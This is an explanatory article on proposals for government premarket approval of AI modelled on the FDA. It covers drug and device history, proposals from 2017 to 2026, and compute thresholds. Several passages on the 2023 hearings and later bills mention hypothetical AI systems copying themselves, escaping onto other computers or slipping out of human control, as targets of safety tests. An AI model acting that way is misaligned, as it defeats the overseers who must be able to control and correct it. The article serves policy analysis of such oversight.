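# Premarket approval for AI: proposals for an "FDA for AI" and their critics

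## How the FDA approves drugs and medical devices

Premarket approval is a rule that bars a company from selling or releasing a product until a regulator has judged the evidence for it sufficient. Since 2017, lawyers, scientists and legislators have proposed such a rule for powerful AI systems. It is usually called "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine can be sold in the United States. Supporters want developers to show that a system is safe enough before the public gets it. Critics doubt that anyone can test a system with thousands of possible uses the way a drug company tests a pill, and they expect the process to cause delays. Much of the dispute depends on details of how the FDA works: who has to prove what, for which use, and to what standard.

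### How the burden of proof moved to the maker

Congress passed the first general federal drug law in 1906. It banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs but required no evidence before a sale, so the government had to catch bad products after they were sold and prove its case. According to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, the Supreme Court held in 1911 that the law did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress banned such claims a year later, but only if they were meant to defraud, so prosecutors had to prove intent. A worthless diabetes "cure" named Banbar was still legal in the 1930s.

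In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of the early antibacterial drug sulfanilamide that would appeal to children. The solvent was a toxic chemical relative of antifreeze. Nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required a test. The mixture killed 107 people by the FDA's count. The following year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, the act required manufacturers to prove a drug was safe before selling it.

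The 1938 rule was weaker than it sounds, because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, and safety was the only criterion in the law. The agency did sometimes demand proof that a drug worked, if its maker claimed it treated a deadly disease for which a good treatment already existed. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts the agency's reasoning that a worthless drug is unsafe when it displaces one that works.

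Thalidomide tested this system in September 1960, when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician whom the FDA had just hired. She found the clinical evidence thin and the data on long-term toxicity missing. She also noticed that the drug put people to sleep but not animals, even in huge doses, and suspected that not all bodies processed it the same way. She asked the company for more data every sixty days, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). By the autumn of 1961 health officials abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children.

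Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market, but the 1938 law that regulated the sale of new drugs put almost no limits on testing them. Merrell had given thalidomide to some 1,200 doctors, and nearly 20,000 people took it in what the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes as an unregulated clinical trial. The FDA later tied 17 deformed births in the country to the drug.

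Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, at first mostly about prices. Thalidomide gave his bill a new purpose, and it became law in October 1962 without its price controls. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* required the government to approve a new drug before it could go on sale, where previously a drug could be sold if the government didn't object. Makers now had to show that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, and they needed the consent of most people who took part in their trials. The law puts the burden of proof on the maker, because the government must refuse a drug not only if tests show it is unsafe, but also if there is "insufficient information" to judge its safety or no "substantial evidence" of the effect its maker claims.

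The law also applied to drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938 on safety alone. The agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to review them in what was called the Drug Efficacy Study. Between 1966 and 1969, thirty panels of six experts examined about 3,400 products with some 16,000 approved uses. They found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA then had to turn the panels' ratings into legal decisions, which makers often fought in court. By 1984, out of 3,443 products, it had found 2,225 effective for at least one use and 1,051 not effective, with 167 cases pending.

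"Not effective" here meant that substantial evidence was lacking, so a few of the 1,051 may have done some good. But doctors had been prescribing the reviewed products for years, and close to a third of them failed the review. That is hard to reconcile with the hope that experience in the market will separate good drugs from useless ones. The study also showed that reviewing products already on sale is slow. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision as recent as May 2026, and a few cases remain open, with the drugs still on the market.

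### One drug, from the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company can test whether a compound lowers blood pressure in rats without permission from the FDA. Before it gives the compound to a person, it must file an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results, manufacturing details and the trial plan. A review board must also first confirm that volunteers will know the drug is experimental and that the trial minimizes the risks to them.

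The FDA then has 30 days to object by imposing a clinical hold, which it says is rare. If it does not object, the trial may begin, just as a drug could be sold under the 1938 law unless the agency objected. In September 2026, the FDA launched a pilot that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to reach this first human trial sooner, Wu (2026) reported in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*.

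Trials in people come in three phases, for which the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, gives typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for side effects and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
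| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps a specific group | 25–30% |

Multiplying the rates in the last column shows that roughly six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human testing get through it successfully.

To sell a new drug, a company files a new drug application with the results of trials it has designed, run and paid for. The FDA's doctors, statisticians and chemists check the results, inspect the factory and analyse samples. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, they consider whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, with benefits that outweigh the risks, whether the label is right, and whether the factory can make the same drug every time. For some applications, the agency also asks a panel of outside experts, whose advice it usually follows.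 The 1962 law allows 180 days for the review, or longer if the company agrees. Since 1992, fees from industry have paid for faster reviews.

The FDA continues to oversee a drug after approving it, because rare harms tend to appear only once the drug is on sale. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a large Phase 3 trial in which all 3,000 participants take it still has about a 74% chance of containing no cases. The maker must report such harms to the FDA, and doctors and patients may also report them. The agency can then order further studies, change the label, restrict distribution or, as a last resort, withdraw its approval.

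### Approval for a stated use

Under the 1962 law, the FDA judges whether a drug is safe and effective when used as its label prescribes, recommends or suggests, rather than in general. The purpose a maker claims for a product is its *intended use*, which determines which patients belong in the trials, what the trials should measure, and how much risk is tolerable. For example, a side effect that would be unacceptable in a sleeping pill may be acceptable in a drug for a fatal cancer.

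In 1950 a federal appeals court ruled that the directions on a drug's label must include the purpose for which the seller offers the drug. Without this rule, the seller of a worthless remedy could have avoided the law by not naming a disease.

Once the blood pressure drug is on the market, a doctor may prescribe it for migraine, although the FDA has seen no evidence that it helps. Using an approved product for a purpose the regulator did not approve is called *off-label use*. It is common, and it is legal because the FDA regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine to doctors. But the agency forbids the company to promote such a use.

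That ban can be a weak deterrent. Zuabi, Patel and Langdorf (2016), in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, describe Neurontin, an epilepsy drug that its maker advertised for migraine, nerve pain and attention deficit disorder, among other unapproved uses. Pfizer paid $430 million to settle the case. The drug's sales had reached about $2.7 billion in one year, and 90% of the profit came from uses the FDA had not approved.

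### The two errors, and how much evidence is enough

A regulator can mistakenly approve a product that is harmful or useless, or hold back one that would have helped. Asking for more evidence makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

Harm from approving a bad drug gets more attention than harm from delaying a good one, because a child hurt by a drug can appear in a newspaper, while a patient who dies waiting for one usually never learns that it existed. One would expect this to make the FDA cautious, and for two decades after 1962 Americans argued over whether the agency was keeping medicines from them that patients in other countries already had.

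The FDA long interpreted "substantial evidence" of a drug's effectiveness to mean at least two good Phase 3 trials, although a 1997 law let it accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as results for a related disease. In February 2026, two of its leaders, Prasad and Makary, made one trial the default. Their paper *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) gives the statistics. By the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of passing two is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000.

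How much this matters depends on what share of the drugs tested work. Suppose companies bring 1,000 drugs to this stage, only 100 of them work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time.

- With one trial, the FDA approves 90 good drugs and 22 or 23 useless ones. One approval in five is a mistake.
- With two trials, fewer than one useless drug gets through, but only 81 good ones do. The other 19 never reach patients.

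If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, one trial does much better, and under 3% of approvals are mistakes.

Prasad and Makary's case is close to this second scenario. They argue that companies now understand how their drugs act on the body and rarely test inert substances, and that a second trial adds little if both have a poor comparison group. The point about comparison groups seems right. The claim that companies rarely test inert substances is less secure, given the FDA's own estimate that only 25–30% of drugs move on from Phase 3, although companies also drop drugs because of cost or side effects. The agency's draft guidance of June 2026 keeps the one-trial approach but warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lax for a drug that looked unlikely to work beforehand, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*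 (2026).

In practice, the FDA had been relying less on the two-trial rule for years. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 on, the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. Because the standard has changed over time, anyone who refers to "FDA-style" evidence should specify which decade they mean.

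The agency can also save time by letting a trial measure a *surrogate endpoint*, which stands in for the outcome of real interest. For example, patients take blood pressure drugs to avoid strokes, but strokes accumulate slowly in a trial, while blood pressure responds within weeks. Tumour size may similarly stand in for survival. If good evidence shows that the surrogate predicts the outcome, the FDA can grant ordinary approval based on it. If the surrogate is only reasonably likely to predict the outcome, the drug may qualify for accelerated approval. According to Zuabi and colleagues, about half of new drug approvals rely on surrogates.

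A drug can improve a surrogate measure, such as a blood count, without making the patient any better off. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, and whose effect later showed up in national death rates. The surrogate worked in that case, but we cannot infer from one success how often surrogates fail to predict a benefit to patients. Prasad and Makary themselves say that a drug tested on a surrogate may need a second trial.

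### The lighter routes for medical devices

Congress extended premarket review to medical devices in 1976, with stricter requirements for riskier devices. Many simple devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. The rest have three main routes to market.

High-risk devices such as pacemakers need full premarket approval, the device review process most similar to drug approval. The maker must give reasonable assurance, usually with clinical data, that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

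Most devices of moderate risk take a shorter path, the 510(k), named after a section of the Act. The maker of a new blood pressure monitor, for example, has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called its predicate, rather than prove from scratch that it works. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must provide data showing that the new device performs as well as the old one. The FDA then "clears" the device, which it distinguishes from "approving" it.

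Clearance is quick because it relies on evidence about the predicate, but this is also its weakness. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, and the chain can run back to a product that was on sale before 1976 and never went through premarket review. Small differences between devices can add up to a large one along the chain.

Under the 1976 scheme, a device with no predicate fell automatically into the high-risk class, however harmless it was. Since 1997, the maker of a novel device of low or moderate risk has been able to use the De Novo route instead. The maker shows that the device is reasonably safe and effective under a set of controls, such as performance tests or labelling rules, and the FDA creates a new category for it. The device can then serve as a predicate, so competitors with similar devices need only a 510(k).

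## The proposals, from Tutt's 2017 article to bills in Congress

The FDA already reviews AI software when a company sells it as a medical device. Supporters of similar reviews for other AI have disagreed most about what the regulator should approve. Before 2023, most wanted approval for particular uses, such as driving a car or matching a suspect's face. After ChatGPT showed how many uses a single system can have, attention turned to approving the system itself.

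### An agency for algorithms

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed banning the sale or distribution of certain algorithms until a federal agency had approved them. The developer would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, much as a drug company does. It would also have to take satisfactory measures against harmful misuse.

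Tutt was worried about machine learning, in which a program works out how to do a task from examples instead of following instructions a person wrote. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, evaluated positions using about 8,000 features, most of which its engineers had chosen and weighted by hand. Giraffe, a chess program from 2015, learned its own features by playing against itself for 72 hours and, by its designer's account, then played about as well as the best hand-built programs. But when a system learns for itself, its makers may not know why it fails. In 2011 IBM's Watson answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and its programmers could only guess why.

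Drugs have the same problem, since chemists often cannot explain how a drug works or predict its side effects. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the drug caused erections. A trial can show whether a drug helps even if nobody knows why. Tutt thought careful trials could do the same for software that nobody fully understands.

Tutt doubted that lawsuits could do this job instead. If a hiring algorithm turns down more women than men, the cause might be a programmer's typo, biased training data or chance, and a court might never find out which. If the employer bought the code from one firm and the data from another, it is also unclear who should pay.

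To decide which algorithms deserve attention, Tutt suggested a scale with five types:

| Type | Nickname | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows fixed instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Does not follow a fixed path, but people can easily predict and explain it |
| 2 | Black box | People find it difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass for human in conversation (the Turing test), which Tutt equates with human-level intelligence |
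| 4 | Singularity | Can keep improving itself |

Most software would sit at the bottom of this scale and escape federal scrutiny altogether. But the scale ranks algorithms by how hard they are to understand, which is a poor guide to how much harm they can do. A simple program can shut down a power station, for example, while a black box may only recommend films. Tutt therefore considered the stakes as well, and his candidates for approval were complex algorithms in critical roles, such as running the power grid, assisting in surgery or driving a car. He left the exact line to the agency.

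Approval was the strongest of several powers Tutt wanted the agency to have. The agency could also publish standards for testing and design, or propose how coders, sellers and users should share liability for an accident. It could make companies disclose how their algorithms work, either to a few outside experts or to everyone. An algorithm that did not need approval might still have to meet some of these lighter requirements.

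Tutt's example of a self-driving car shows how demanding approval could be. The developer would have to show, with 95% confidence, that its car had fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the rate for ordinary driving in 2012. A car with exactly that rate has a chance of about e^(−1.13N/100,000,000) of covering N miles without a fatal accident, which falls to 5% at about 265 million miles. The developer would therefore need to log that many miles without a fatal accident, which would take a fleet of 1,000 cars more than two and a half years if each drove 100,000 miles a year. A single fatal accident would raise the requirement to about 420 million miles. Simulated driving would be quicker, but the agency would have to decide how far to trust the simulator.

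The agency could also attach conditions, for example by approving a cruise control system for highways only. Selling an unapproved algorithm, or using an approved one off-label, could bring legal penalties. This rule would be stricter than drug law, which allows doctors to prescribe off-label.

Tutt wanted one federal agency to do all this, because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and separate regulators could treat it differently. He based the agency's structure on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. Before then, the bank regulators had little interest in using their power to protect borrowers, and the Federal Trade Commission, which did want to protect them, lacked the power. He expected a similar problem if each safety agency had authority over a small part of AI.

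Tutt argued in 2017 that Congress should act before algorithms caused a disaster, and pointed out that it had strengthened the FDA only after disasters. He answered the objection that it was too soon to regulate by saying that algorithms improve so fast that "too soon" could become "too late" with little time in between.

The history supports Tutt on how the FDA got its powers, but it also shows why acting before a disaster is difficult. Almost any toxicity test would have prevented the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937, so Congress knew afterward what kind of test was needed. A legislature that acts in advance has to guess which test will matter.

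### Trials for news feeds and an office for face recognition

In 2019 Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Olaf Groth applied the drug model to social media in Wired's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*. The software that chooses what people see online learns from every click. The two argued that it also changes people's tastes, making people more predictable and more extreme, though its designers assumed that it was only discovering those tastes.

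Software companies test whether new code works and whether an update slows the system down. Nitzberg and Groth compared these tests to checking a drug for contaminants without testing its active ingredient. They wanted an oversight body to begin with computer simulations of a product's effects on society. The developer could then release the product to a small group of users, and later to the whole market. The body would employ psychologists and sociologists as well as programmers. It would examine some products more closely than others, just as the FDA examines drugs more closely than dietary supplements.

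They did not set a pass mark or say what would happen to a product that failed. A drug acts on one body at a time, so a few hundred patients can reveal a lot about it. But a news feed may do its worst damage when millions of people use it and react to one another, which the small trial in the middle stage would miss. The simulation would have to detect that damage, and a regulator would need good reason to believe its results before using them to block a product.

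In *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines* (Harvard Business Review, 2021), the philosopher Carissa Véliz called for testing predictive algorithms in randomized controlled trials, which compare groups that differ only by chance. She wanted trials because these algorithms can make their own predictions come true. For example, if an algorithm marks a borrower as risky, the bank may charge her more interest. If the higher payments then push her into default, the algorithm appears to have been right. The bank cannot tell from its records alone whether such borrowers would have defaulted anyway, but it could find out by assigning interest rates at random in a trial.

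By then, Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020) had set out a much more complete design for one technology in *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild*, proposing a federal office for software that detects, identifies or analyses faces. Tests had shown that many such systems were less accurate for some groups than for others. In a 2018 study, commercial software misjudged the gender of dark-skinned women more often than that of other people. Several US cities had stopped their own agencies from using face recognition, but many of the bans around the country were due to expire within one to five years. Learned-Miller and colleagues wanted a permanent body that would keep its expertise.

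Learned-Miller and colleagues started from intended use, as drug approval does. A maker of face recognition software would have to state whose faces the software is for, who may operate it and where, what lighting and image quality it needs, and which decisions it may support. They suggested that Congress could make any other use illegal. They also wanted products to check their own inputs where possible, so that a system given a blank photograph would warn the operator instead of returning a name.

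The office would then place each type of use in one of three classes:

- **Low risk:** sorting personal photographs, or adding digital accessories to a selfie.
- **Medium risk:** unlocking a phone, or checking a face when someone renews a driving licence.
- **High risk:** comparing a suspect with a database of felons, or judging whether an applicant is suitable for a job.

Learned-Miller and colleagues wanted a second check for the riskier uses, like a doctor's decision that an approved drug suits a particular patient. The office would approve a system for a type of setting, such as shops, and someone would separately review its use in a particular shop. A photo-sorting app might not need this second review. Face recognition in police body cameras might need general approval, then the agreement of the affected communities, then training and certification for each officer.

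Their longest example is a free kiosk in a pharmacy that photographs customers and looks for signs of an overactive thyroid. A false alarm could cause anxiety and bias the doctor who follows it up, while someone given the all-clear might skip a check-up. The authors provisionally called this medium risk, since people the kiosk misses might not have been screened otherwise. They still wanted extensive evidence that it worked across different populations.

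After approval, makers and users of medium- and high-risk systems would have to record known errors and harms, and persistent problems could lead to a recall. Fees from companies would help pay for the reviews.

The second layer of review would be the most useful part of this scheme and probably the most expensive. Software that works well in one city can fail in another with a different population or worse cameras, and a general approval would not reveal that. But the United States has around 18,000 police agencies, so a single high-risk use could require thousands of local reviews.

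Learned-Miller and colleagues also decided against regulating components directly. A company that built its product with another firm's face-matching software would have to prove that the whole product worked. They expected this to push suppliers to test and document their components. That is plausible when each product has one clear purpose and a maker who understands it, but much less so when a component provides nearly all of a product's capabilities and thousands of small firms build on it.

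### What the Senate heard in May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It ran on a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks, most of them not chosen by its developer. On May 16, 2023, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on how to regulate such systems. Its chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording in which software that had cloned his voice read a speech written by ChatGPT.

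The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains three different answers to Senator John Kennedy's request that witnesses propose specific rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, gave the most direct support for the FDA model. His first proposal was a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment. If a company plans to release something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it."

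Marcus wanted the developer to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the product's benefits outweigh its harms. Qualified scientists from outside the company would judge the case. An agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. Earlier that year he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He now told the senators that the pause should apply to deployment, until developers had good safety cases.

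One of Marcus's examples, Auto-GPT, would have been hard to stop under this plan. It was a free program that let a language model use the internet and work with source code, and Marcus thought an agency should have demanded reassurance about its security before it was released. But as he explained, someone outside OpenAI built it a few weeks after the company released a set of add-ons for ChatGPT. A reviewer of the add-ons could have prevented it only by foreseeing what strangers would do with them. And once a free program is online, people can copy it whatever the agency decides.

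Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to build or release certain systems. A licence can cover the firm or the product, and Altman did not clearly choose between them. He proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, including a test of whether they can copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would check the results.

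Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the line should be. Altman said the easiest way to set it was by the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the limit would have to change as methods improved. He thought a list of dangerous abilities would be more accurate, and suggested including manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects.

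In 2023 Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the tools his company was creating should need a licence. But he later told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, the ability to match people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time.

Senator Dick Durbin could not remember large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. Large companies may want regulation because a heavy rule can protect the firms that can afford to follow it. Marcus warned the senators about this, and Altman said the pressure should fall on companies such as OpenAI and Google. Altman's proposed threshold would have spared small firms at first, but a small firm that caught up would then have needed permission from an agency that already knew its larger rivals well.

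Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, did not want a new AI agency. She called for "precision regulation", with the strictest rules for the uses that could do the most harm. A company using AI in a high-risk setting would have to test it for bias and other effects on the public, and attest to the testing. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. She thought existing regulators could handle much of this within their own fields, although she agreed with Senator Chris Coons that they lacked resources and legal powers. Her model was the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which sorts uses by risk and bans a few.

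Hirono questioned whether this could work for a system like ChatGPT. The same tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud, and its developer does not know in advance how it will be used. This is a serious problem for any rule based only on use. A rule based only on the model has the opposite weakness, because licensing GPT-4 would do little to show whether a bank was using it fairly to assess loans. Congress could require both kinds of review. Under questioning, Montgomery conceded that some tools might need a licence, and Altman conceded that the law should limit what a deployed model does as well as what it can do.

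The sharpest doubts about a new agency came from the two senators who led the subcommittee. Its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that companies would outmaneuver any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. He said that for every success in government regulation, one could think of five failures, and included the FDA among his examples.

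### From licences to compulsory tests

In July 2023 the same subcommittee heard from Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded the Berkeley centre that Nitzberg directs. Russell wanted Congress to ban certain behaviour outright. People would have a right to know whether they were talking to a machine, and no algorithm could decide to kill a human. An off switch would shut down any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. Regulators would take systems off the market if they broke the rules. Russell did not accept that compliance was too difficult for language models.

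Unlike a drug review, which weighs benefits against risks, Russell's rules would require a company to withdraw a model that helped terrorists build a biological weapon, however useful it was otherwise. Much of the enforcement would come after release. But a company that could not predict its model's behaviour would risk losing the product, so it would have good reason to test the model thoroughly beforehand.

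That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law. Despite their earlier doubts, they proposed licensing by an independent oversight body. Developers would need a licence for sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and for AI with high-risk uses, such as face recognition. To keep a licence, a developer would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks, control the quality of its data and report incidents. The body could audit applicants. The framework would also let people sue AI companies for harm, the approach Hawley had preferred.

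The senators had combined Altman's proposal to license powerful models with Montgomery's concern about dangerous uses. But their framework was a short outline that left open how capable a model had to be before its developer needed a licence, and how good the test results had to be.

Two years later the same senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It covers systems whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. The Department of Energy would test them for dangers such as loss of human control and use by hostile groups. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, including a model's code and its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

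This bill lacks the central feature of drug approval, the regulator's duty to refuse a product without sufficient evidence, although people sometimes call it an FDA for AI. It sets no standard that a system must meet in testing, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its system even if the tests went badly. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which could decide whether to add a power of refusal.

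This makes the bill easier to defend than the 2023 framework, because nobody has to decide yet how safe an AI system must be, and a later Congress would have real results to work with. But the government could discover a serious danger and have no power under the bill to stop the release.

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pushed for a vote on their bill. By then, competing proposals included a bill from Senator Mark Warner and a draft from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Representative Jay Obernolte's discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), has sections on transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection. These rules would apply to developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

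Altman had meanwhile turned against approval. At a May 2025 Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he opposed regulations that could slow American companies down, as Fortune's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (2025) reported. When Cruz asked about requiring government approval in advance, Altman said it would be disastrous. In 2023 he had told senators that a badly designed agency might slow American industry and let China move ahead, but he had treated this as a danger to avoid when setting up the agency, rather than a reason to oppose prior approval altogether.

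Sam Altman returned to Washington in June 2026 to argue against proposals to make developers get approval before releasing new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). He asked Congress to spend more on AI testing at the Department of Commerce, which already tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A longer version of the story in the Miami Herald adds that OpenAI wanted the department to hire scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. President Trump had issued an executive order asking for voluntary government testing days before the visit, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

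One argument for this position is that a government without expert testers would judge AI models poorly. Blumenthal made a similar point about new agencies in 2023. Building that expertise first would be useful whatever Congress decides later. But the change is hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier testimony, in which he named help with biological agents as a good reason to require a licence. In 2026 his company wanted government specialists to test for that danger, yet he opposed letting the government block a release.

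Altman and the two senators have all moved away from the licensing they favoured in 2023 and now support government testing. They disagree about whether a developer should be able to decline the test. The table compares the main proposals on this and other points.

| Proposal | What it covers | What the developer must show | Who decides | What happens on refusal or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
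| Tutt, 2017 | Complex algorithms in critical roles | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use, and safeguards against misuse | A new federal agency | No sale, with penalties for unapproved sales or off-label use |
| Nitzberg and Groth, 2019 | Algorithms that influence people on a large scale | Acceptable effects in simulations and then in a small group | A new oversight body | Left open |
| Learned-Miller and colleagues, 2020 | Face recognition, with stricter rules for riskier uses | Safety and effectiveness for a detailed intended use, including across different groups | A new federal office, with local reviews for high-risk uses | No sale, and possible recall of approved products |
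| Marcus, May 2023 | AI systems for very large numbers of people | A safety case that benefits outweigh harms | A new agency with outside scientists | No wide release, and possible recall later |
| Altman, May 2023 | Models above a threshold of capability or computing power | Passing results on safety tests, with independent audits | A new licensing agency | No licence, or loss of an existing one |
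| Montgomery, May 2023 | High-risk uses of AI | An assessment of bias and other effects on the public | Mostly existing regulators | Bans on the most dangerous uses, but no general approval system |
| Russell, July 2023 | AI systems that cross forbidden lines | That the system stays within the rules | Regulators | Removal from the market |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Sophisticated general-purpose models and AI for high-risk uses | Testing before deployment, risk management, data controls and incident reporting | An independent oversight body | No licence |
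| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Participation in government tests, with no pass mark | The Department of Energy runs the tests | A fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying without taking part, but no penalty for bad results |
| Altman, June 2026 | New AI models | Nothing as a condition of release | The developer, with more government testing available | The government cannot refuse |

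## Choosing which systems need approval, and at what point

No regulator could review every piece of software, so a premarket approval law has to say which systems need review. Tutt ranked algorithms mainly by how hard they are to understand. Lawmakers since then have mostly looked at how much computing power went into training a model, what the model can do, or what people use it for. The criterion they choose also limits when a review can happen. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until there is a model to test.

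### Computing power

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more damage. For a common type of large language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple estimate:

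training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's learned weights, and a token is a word or part of one. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to adjust the model.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below California's threshold of 10^26. An error of 30%, the margin the Commission allows in these estimates, would not change either result.

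Four laws now use such a line or will soon:

| Law | Line | In force | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Since January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework |
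| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | From January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports and registration of large developers |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, plus other criteria | Since January 2026 | Manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life |

In South Korea, a model must also use state-of-the-art technology, according to the law firm ZwillGen. California and New York define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

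None of these laws makes a developer wait for a regulator to approve a model. New York came closest. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version signed in December 2025 banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed the ban in March 2026. Large developers will still have to file an ownership statement and pay a fee before they develop or run a frontier model in the state. This is a kind of registration that doesn't require an official to judge whether the model is safe.

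Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the best case for a compute threshold. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a company that rents out the computers can check the figure. It also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold exempts most small firms. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs around $100 million. They also show that the number of models covered depends heavily on where the threshold is set. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to have crossed 10^25, and none was known to have crossed 10^26.

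But a developer can get much of a large model's skill with less computation through *distillation*, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". If a company trains a student with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, some of them generated by the 400-billion-parameter model above, the same formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

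Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computing power. At that rate, a student would need about 1.4 × 10^25 operations to match its teacher, which is still above the European threshold. They also give examples of students around ten times smaller than their teachers, though a smaller student may not be as good. A slightly worse student may still concern a regulator, because if the teacher can help someone make a weapon, the student may be able to as well.

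The Commission's non-binding guidelines close part of this gap. A developer need not count the operations used to train the teacher, but should count those the teacher used to write private training data, including any text the developer discarded. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher in this example could write as many as 8 trillion tokens before the student's total reached 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest assuming that reusing an older model can cut the computing power needed by up to a factor of ten. The student would then count as 3.6 × 10^25, enough for the European rules to apply but not the American ones. New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended version does not.

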